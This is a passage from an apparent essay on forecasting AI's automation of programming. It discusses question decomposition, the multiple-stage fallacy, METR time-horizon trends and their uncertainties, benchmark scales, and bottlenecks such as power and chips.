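| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
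| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or more, but with only one of the four smaller ones. The paper reports a roughly 20-fold gain on the large quantities, but calculates it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them is more natural for ratios and gives a smaller gain, with estimates for the middle two of the six improving by factors of 1.7 and 6.6.

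The problem about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting a question can make the estimate worse. People's guesses varied as much for each part as for the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate, and the errors compounded. The typical participant was off by a factor of two even on the US population, which a forecaster can look up.

Splitting also did little to reduce overconfidence. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. With splitting, the figures were 33% and 9%.

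MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting a question only when the forecaster can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the target. It also suggests splitting the same question in several ways and reconciling the answers.

These experiments are better evidence for Fermi estimates than for chains of probabilities. Participants estimated existing quantities, often enormous ones, and splitting helped most where direct guesses were wildly wrong. A 40% forecast can't be too low by a factor of 90. The researchers also supplied the parts, whereas forecasters usually have to choose their own. In a small side test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who chose their own parts were less accurate than 11 who were given them, though the difference could have been due to chance. Evidence on forecasting itself comes from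 work on time series. Tessier and Armstrong (2015) report that, in an earlier study, forecasting the current level of a series and its change separately reduced errors by 23%.

Tests on AI forecasters use questions closer to the ones considered here, and their results are weaker. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four language models, using 100 yes-or-no questions about future events. Asking the models to break the event into parts worsened their average Brier score by 0.007, and asking for a Fermi estimate worsened it by 0.008. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones might make better use of the same prompts.

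In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took each question and generated related ones whose probabilities had to fit together. For example, a candidate's chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote can't exceed the chance of winning by at least 1%. An AI forecaster answered each question separately, and its answers often broke such rules. A second model then read all the answers and the reasoning behind them, and revised them together. This reduced inconsistencies by 82–90% and the average Brier score by 9.3%. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the reasoning. Without it, the second model reduced the Brier score by only 2.7%, about the same as the 2.8% reduction from adjusting the probabilities until they were consistent.

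### Finding parts that matter

Splitting a question is useful only if the forecast depends on the parts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find such parts. The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change that estimate substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 checkable questions. Eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

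An event in a conditional tree doesn't have to be necessary for the outcome, as a link in a chain does. Suppose a forecaster gives an Automated Coder a 40% chance by 2032, and gives AI a 30% chance of completing month-long software tasks by the end of 2028. The forecaster would raise the 40% to 75% if AI completes such tasks by then, and lower it to 25% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent because 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40. If the weighted average were not 40%, the forecaster would have to change at least one of the numbers.

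The calculation also shows how useful the question is. On average, its answer will move the forecast by 21 percentage points. A question about an event with a 1% chance would move the forecast by only about one point on average, even if the event would raise it to 95%, because the event probably won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues used a related measure and found that their questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. That figure is rough because it comes from only eight forecasters, and it measures how much people expect to change their minds rather than how much their forecasts improve.

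AI models, at least, are poor at guessing beforehand which parts of a question will matter to their own forecasts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the factual questions on which their forecasts would disagree, then had them forecast the same event repeatedly to find the actual disagreements. For one basketball game, a model named free throws in advance, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. The predicted and actual lists overlapped less than they would have if their contents had been shuffled at random. The predicted lists may still have been right about basketball, because a factor that every forecast treats the same way doesn't count as a disagreement, even if the result of the game depends on it. Still, it seems sensible to revise how a question is divided after doing the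 research.

### The multiple-stage objection

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance of passing each, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. By March 2016 Trump had passed four. At 50% each, his chance of passing the other two would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

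Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. Yudkowsky thinks people who do this tend to make three mistakes: they don't adjust the later probabilities to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, they overlook other routes to the outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, adds that 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015, but that its implication was more doubtful: a candidate who had already got through four stages would still have only an even chance at each remaining one.

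The same mistake is easy to make with programming. Suppose an Automated Coder requires five advances, and a forecaster, considering each on its own, gives it 80%. Multiplying gives 0.8⁵, or 33%. This is correct if the advances are independent, but in AI they often have common causes, such as more compute or better training methods. If each of the other four is 95% likely once the first has happened, the answer is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or 65%.

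The forecaster can reach 65% without changing the original judgment that each advance has an 80% chance. A later advance might have a 95% chance if the first happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80. Judging the advances separately does little to narrow the overall forecast, because if five advances each have an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen can be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how they are related.

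Reluctance to give high probabilities can distort a forecast as much. If ten steps each have a 98% chance given the ones before, the outcome has an 82% chance. A forecaster who lowers each step to 90%, because 98% sounds overconfident, gets 35%. Leaving out other routes to the outcome also makes the estimate too low. If the main route to an Automated Coder has a 65% chance, and some other approach would succeed in a fifth of the cases where it fails, the total is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 72%.

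Yudkowsky recommends avoiding this style of reasoning altogether. One target of the criticism was Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long chain to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that the probabilities were already conditional and that the alternative routes were too unlikely to matter. He also argued that two examples don't establish a fallacy, and that businesses estimate fairly well how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step. In a comment reposted under Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter recalls that the best forecasters in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project used the method all the time.

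Kaufman is right that the method is valid. The chain rule is a mathematical identity, so if the product is wrong, at least one of the conditional probabilities is wrong. But Kaufman concedes that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb their implications, and sees this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. Businesses can also measure the rate at each step, while someone forecasting an Automated Coder has to imagine it. One safeguard is to ask, before judging each step, what would most likely explain the success of all the earlier ones. Another is to repeat the forecast with fewer steps. If five steps give 33% and two steps covering the same events give 60%, some of the numbers need to change.

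### The unpacking effect

The way a forecaster describes the possibilities can also change the probabilities they assign. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, found that people judge a hypothesis to be more likely when someone spells out what it includes. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two are the same. Spelling out the alternatives to a hypothesis makes it seem less likely.

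A forecaster may overestimate the chance that AI will take over programming after listing many ways it could happen, or underestimate it after listing many obstacles. For example, Kaufman's first cryonics estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which Kaufman later reduced.

Always lowering the total won't reliably correct this, because the effect can run the other way. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the probabilities of the parts sometimes added up to too much and sometimes to too little. A better precaution is to describe success and failure in similar detail and check that the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 100%.

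### Counting each influence once

Splitting a forecast into a trend, bottlenecks and enablers can also lead a forecaster to count the same influence twice. A measured trend already includes the effects of the bottlenecks and enablers present during the measurement period, so only a change in them justifies an adjustment.

Suppose some measure of AI's coding ability has grown fourfold each year, with a factor of 2 coming from more compute and another factor of 2 from better algorithms. If chips were scarce throughout, the fourfold trend already reflects that scarcity, and the forecaster needs to adjust for it only if compute's contribution is likely to change. For example, if that contribution is likely to fall to 1.5 while algorithms still contribute a factor of 2, growth should slow to threefold.

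Enablers work the same way. If AI tools made research 20% faster during the measured period and will soon make it 80% faster, the trend should speed up by at most 1.8 ÷ 1.2, or a factor of 1.5. Using the full 1.8 would count the original 20% twice.

The rule also applies when a forecaster combines a trend with a chain of steps. Someone who has already slowed the trend to allow for possible new regulation shouldn't also multiply the final probability by the chance that no regulation passes.

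## Extending a trend

A trend is the past course of a measured quantity, together with a rule for extending it. A forecaster has to choose what to measure, what scale to use, how far back to look, what curve to fit and how much error to allow. These choices can change the forecast a great deal. In January 2026, the best AI on METR's tests could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. Extending METR's trend to the end of the year gives a task length of 18 hours if the line starts with models from 2019, and 87 hours if it starts with models from 2024.

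### How METR measures a time horizon

Most programming benchmarks are useful only for a short time. Scores stay near zero while the test is too hard, rise quickly, and then approach the maximum, where the test no longer distinguishes between the best systems. METR's time horizon is a length of time rather than a percentage score, so it has no built-in maximum.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for version 1.1 of METR's test, which METR used for most of 2026:

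1. METR assembles 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate.
3. Each AI attempts the tasks several times without human help. METR records whether it succeeds and ignores how long it takes.
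4. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success *p* to the human time *t*: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*. A larger α means a more capable AI, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
5. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so log₂ *t* = α / β.
6. METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

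Suppose an AI has α = 4.74 and β = 0.6, with *t* in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^7.9 minutes, or about four hours. Its chance of success is 77% on a one-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

A four-hour horizon means roughly that the AI can do half of the tasks that take a person four hours. It doesn't usually mean that the AI has an even chance on each of them. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, whereas the type of curve METR uses would predict about 60%. The four hours also aren't how long the AI works, and the AI can't necessarily do everything that takes a person less time.

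METR measures public models and sometimes skips releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An Automated Coder would probably exist inside a company before the public could use it, so the public trend may lag behind its arrival.

### Saturation and the November 2026 update

Time horizons have no maximum, but the tasks used to measure them only go up to a certain length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* lists only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because METR can't tell how long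 a task an AI can do without tasks that it fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the test nearly saturated.

METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present them as evidence about how far AI can speed up AI research. The new set includes more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than any in the old one (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the 50% horizon has reached about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

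The update has limits that matter for extending the trend. The lengths of the longest tasks are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them. The trend also describes work that a program can check, and the models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Choosing a scale

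A percentage score can't rise in a straight line for long because it can't exceed 100%. If a score rises from 50% to 70% in a year, a straight line puts it at 90% a year later and 110% the year after that. Forecasters avoid this by extending the trend in the logit of the score, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The logits of 50% and 70% are 0 and 0.85. Adding 0.85 each year gives scores of 84% and then 93%, and the forecast never reaches 100%.

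The logit also gives more weight to progress near the top. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the odds of a right answer, as does going from 50% to 67%. Someone looking at the raw scores might think progress had stalled when the system had halved its errors. But the logit can't restore information that a saturated test no longer provides. On a test with 100 questions, one lucky answer can take a system from 98% to 99%, which looks like a large gain on this scale.

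On many tests, the usable range of scores is narrower than 0% to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and that errors in a benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100%. The forecaster should rescale such scores before converting them to logits. If the usable range runs from 25% to 95%, a score of 81% is 80% of the way up, so the forecaster should convert 80% rather than 81%.

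Time horizons need a different scale because they have no upper limit and have grown by multiples. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from 10 hours to 20, and a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.

### Joining many benchmarks

Another way to get around saturation is to join many tests together. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method that Ho and colleagues describe. The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. It assumes that

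score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the inverse of the logit. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2 and the model's capability is 0.5 above the difficulty, it should score σ(1), or 73%.

Models that have taken several tests link the benchmarks. Suppose one model scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one. The new test must be harder, and its results can then place later models on the same scale as earlier ones that took only the old test. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. (The published index uses different numbers for the same scale.)

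The fit doesn't use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues also related capability to METR's time horizons and found that

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 *C* − 4.58).

A gain of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, which is a doubling about every four months. The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, so a forecaster who says that progress is "accelerating" has to specify the scale.

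The four-month figure is close to METR's estimate for models since 2023, but the two are only partly independent, because Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to calculate the conversion. The index also reduces each model to a single number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than the index predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. For a question about programming, the time horizon is the more relevant measure, and the index is a useful check on it.

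### Choosing a window

METR's estimates of the doubling time vary by more than a factor of two depending on which models it includes. The table compares version 1.0 of its test, which had 170 tasks, with version 1.1.

| Models released since | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
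| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The results for 2019 match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. For models since 2023, the pace rose mainly because METR changed the tasks. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower early estimates and higher late ones made the trend line steeper, although the models were the same. Version 1.1's 95% interval for the period since 2023, from 107 to 161 days, still overlaps with version 1.0's.

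People repeating a doubling time can easily lose track of the period it covers. Newsroom America gives four months as the pace on METR's original plot, but the trend METR published in March 2025 doubled about every seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows what the choice can do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looks back at a prediction from 14 January 2026 for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Over 365 days, a doubling time of *d* days gives a horizon of 5 × 2^(365/*d*) hours:

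| Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| 212 days | 16 hours |
| 118 days | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra started from the long-run pace of a little less than two doublings a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours (a doubling time of 161 days), with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours (230 days) and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours (122 days). Cotra therefore gave less than a 20% chance to a doubling time of 118 days or less.

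Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Even at the slow pace of one doubling every 212 days, that horizon would grow from early February to about 35 hours by the end of December. By March, Cotra no longer thought 24 hours very plausible and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

One measurement is an uncertain basis for a forecast. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, at the bottom of the confidence interval, the slow pace would lead to only about 16 hours by the end of the year. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and also relied on other evidence, including the long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved and the web browser and C compiler that AI agents had written, projects that would take people weeks or months.

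GPT-6 Astra, released in September, raised the record time horizon to about a working week, near Cotra's original 80th percentile. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks again. Still, if the horizon had doubled every 212 days from Opus 4.5's five hours, it would have reached only about 14 hours by GPT-6 Astra's release. Doubling every 118 days would have brought it to about 30 hours.

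A trend fitted to a short, recent window relies on few models, so one unusual result can change the slope. A longer window averages out such results but assumes that the causes of progress have stayed the same. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. A forecaster should have a reason for the window's start date, such as a change in how companies train models, and should report what other windows would give.

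The choice of window affects predicted time horizons much more than predicted dates. With a starting horizon of five hours, version 1.1's doubling times of 196 and 89 days give horizons after two years that differ by a factor of 23. AI would complete a month-long task of 167 working hours in September 2028 with the longer doubling time and in March 2027 with the shorter. These waiting times differ by only a factor of 2.2, because they are proportional to the doubling time.

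### Has growth begun to level off?

A straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes a constant doubling time. Growth could instead follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly, slows after an inflection point and levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The fit placed the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

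That comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to logarithms. Measured in minutes, a 20% error on a model with a three-hour horizon counts for far more than a hundredfold error on a model with a horizon of a few seconds, so the sigmoid had to match only the last few models closely. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable. They say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

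Later models have ruled out this particular sigmoid. Its inflection point is in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of around 100 minutes. A sigmoid is at half its maximum at the inflection point, so this one should level off at about 200 minutes. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 318 minutes.

A sigmoid with a higher ceiling is much harder to rule out. At a tenth of its ceiling, a sigmoid is only about 10% below the exponential it first followed, and METR can't measure a time horizon nearly that precisely. The trend alone therefore can't rule out a ceiling at ten times the present level.

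Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for the growth that doesn't depend on their fitted date. They model an AI's ability as the product of its basic language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own sigmoid. Such a product can look exponential as long as new sigmoids keep starting, and it levels off after the last one. In their fit, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. METR's November update shows no slowdown, but the argument is a good reason for forecasters to ask what will drive the next several doublings.

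### Is growth faster than exponential?

If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the one before. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress at Anthropic over the preceding year was about twice as fast as over the year before, measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

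Growth of this kind soon leads to extreme forecasts. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, so the curve reaches infinity in three years. No real quantity can do that, so anyone who uses such a curve also has to say when the acceleration will stop.

A single increase in speed doesn't show that the acceleration will continue. The Anthropic comparison is equally consistent with a one-time jump from one steady pace to a faster one. Outsiders also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

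The public measurements don't settle whether growth is accelerating. In early 2026 horizons seemed to be growing faster, but Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted that saturation made it impossible to tell whether this was real or a statistical artifact. The 3.6-month doubling time in the November update, about 110 days, lies between version 1.1's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different tasks and time windows, but they don't show the doubling time steadily shrinking. It seems reasonable to give accelerating growth a substantial probability without treating it as the established trend.

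### Are equal ratios equally hard?

On METR's straight line, every tenfold increase in task length counts as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They fitted a flexible curve that let difficulty rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, rather than assuming that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans.

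The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take a person 20 minutes were not much harder for an AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve also did better than a version of METR's method at predicting results on tasks it hadn't been fitted to, on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

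A window that starts in 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, includes several doublings that may have required little improvement. A forecaster who expects later doublings to come as easily could be too optimistic.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, however, and for the strongest AIs their curve nearly coincides with METR's. They also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates followed METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's line therefore seems to track some kind of ability well, even where "time horizon" isn't quite the right name for it.

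The more serious problem concerns tasks longer than those METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line, so there could be another flat stretch or a steep one. Cotra argues that a flat stretch is possible because projects that take people months usually consist of smaller pieces, much as a school test with a hundred questions consists of a hundred short tasks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then handle projects of almost any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

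*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

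The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If every horizon is really 2.3 times shorter than METR estimates, AI is 1.2 doublings behind where it seems. At 3.6 months per doubling, that makes the predicted date a little over four months later.

An error that grows with task length would be worse. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger engineers attempted METR's harder tasks. If they did, those tasks could look shorter than they are, and progress could look too slow. Errors in the estimated times of long tasks could instead make progress look too fast. Suppose horizons seem to have grown from 5 to 40 hours, which is three doublings, but METR has overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two. Horizons have then doubled only twice, and a doubling time of 3.6 months should be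 5.4 months.

### How much error to allow

Progress won't follow even the right curve exactly. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, 2016) derives a way to calculate how far a forecast is likely to miss, and tests it on the past costs of 53 technologies. It treats the logarithm of the forecast quantity as a random walk with drift, which means that in each period the logarithm changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*.

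A forecaster who looks *t* periods ahead faces two sources of error. The *t* future shocks add up to a variance of *K*²*t*. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* past steps, and the variance of that estimate is *K*²/*m*. An error in the drift repeats in every future period, so its effect on the forecast is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large. The total is

variance of the forecast error = *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

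Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 has eight quarters of past growth to work from. The time horizon has grown by an average of 0.7 doublings per quarter, or about one doubling every 131 days, and the quarterly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings (a made-up figure). Starting from five hours, the central forecast after four quarters is 2.8 doublings, or about 35 hours. The variance is 0.25 × (4 + 16/8) = 1.5, so the standard deviation is 1.22 doublings. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 1.57 doublings, each way. That is about a factor of 3, so the interval runs from about 12 to 103 hours.

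The equivalent range from the 20th to the 80th percentile is 17 to 71 hours, wider than Cotra's 15 to 40. The 80% interval should be wider still, because the forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same eight steps. Using Student's *t* distribution to allow for this gives 10 to 116 hours.

Uncertainty about the drift accounts for more of the variance over longer periods: a third after four quarters, half after eight (when *t* equals *m*), and 60% after twelve. After twelve quarters, the interval from the simpler calculation runs from about 150 to about 19,000 hours, or from less than a month of work to more than nine years.

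The random walk and METR's fitted line also start their forecasts from different points. With METR's line, an unusually strong model counts as scatter around the trend, so the next model should be closer to the line. A random walk starts from the latest value, so an unusually high value raises every later forecast. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours makes sense if the model was that capable, but not if the estimate was too high. Forecasters can compromise by starting between the line and the latest measurement, and closer to the line when the measurement is noisy.

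Farmer and Lafond had to allow neighbouring shocks to be correlated to match the errors in their historical data. Their formula also assumes that the drift stays constant. It doesn't account for growth levelling off or accelerating, or for a horizon meaning something different when it is measured on longer tasks.

For programming, the trend has to reach the level an Automated Coder requires, which Kokotajlo put at an 80% time horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and that its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, or 8 hours. The 80% horizon would then have to grow 250-fold, which takes about eight doublings. It would reach 2,000 hours in early 2029 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in spring 2031 if each took seven. Requiring a three-year horizon instead would add only about six months at the faster pace.

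## Bottlenecks: what could slow the trend

A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the output of a whole process, however much the other inputs and steps improve. If every change to a company's software needs approval from one of five engineers, and each engineer can approve ten changes a day, the company can release at most 50 changes a day, even if AI writes 500.

People also use "bottleneck" for obstacles that work differently. A friction, such as a week of paperwork before each company can start using an AI tool, slows progress without capping it. A hard limit, such as the speed of light, is a cap that no effort or money can raise. A missing capability is something AI can't yet do. It becomes a bottleneck if people can't do that part of the work fast enough themselves, and stops being one once a model learns to do it.

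### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how little a computer gains from speeding up only part of a job. Suppose the whole job takes one unit of time, and a fraction *f* of it becomes *s* times faster. That part now takes *f*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*, so the overall speed-up is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it gets done 5.3 times faster. If AI does that 90% a hundred times faster, the job gets done 9.2 times faster. It can't get done more than ten times faster, because the other 10% still takes a tenth of the original time.

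How much AI can speed up software development depends on how much of the work is writing code. If coding takes 30% of the time needed to produce a new feature, doubling its speed makes the whole process only 1.18 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times faster.

The law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but it may not. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, with 30 for writing code, 20 for reviewing it and 50 for everything else. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls to 73 hours. But if the AI's code takes twice as long to review, the total is 93 hours, and the saving shrinks from 27 hours to 7.

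### Four tests for a proposed bottleneck

Almost any forecast about AI can attract a long list of possible bottlenecks. Four questions help to decide which ones should change it:

1. Does it bind before the target date? A shortage that begins in 2035 doesn't affect a forecast for 2030.
2. Can something substitute for it?
3. Will money relieve it in time? High prices can bring in new supply, but some things take years to build at any price.
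4. Is it already in the trend? METR's trend already reflects a scarcity of chips, so only a worse shortage justifies a slower forecast.

### Power, chips, data and latency

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether the compute used for the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training. For each of four inputs, Epoch AI estimated how much would exist by 2030, how much one developer could get, and how large a training run that amount would support.

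Epoch AI's power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected US data centers to have about 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to other uses. The largest AI company might be able to put 26% of the remaining 30 into one training run, or about 8 gigawatts.

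The central estimate for power was therefore just enough. The ranges were wide:

| Input | Largest training run possible by 2030 (operations) | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1 to 10 times |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 to 25 times |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 15 to 500 times |

Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030, and that power would limit it first, followed by chips. Errors in these estimates matter less than the ranges suggest, because when demand grows fourfold a year, a supply four times larger than expected supports only one more year of growth.

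Spending more can only partly relieve a power shortage. Epoch AI estimated that building gas plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of the hardware at 2024 prices, and that a plant could be ready in under two years. But a new transmission line takes about ten years, and the average wait to connect a power plant to the US grid had reached five years. Developers can get around local shortages by splitting a training run between sites. So far, power hasn't stopped the largest projects. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Future projects will be harder to power. An Epoch AI projection covered in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* estimates that the leading supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by June 2030.

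The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. A few developers can outgrow the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But if their compute grew fourfold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% in about three years, so fourfold growth could hardly last beyond 2028.

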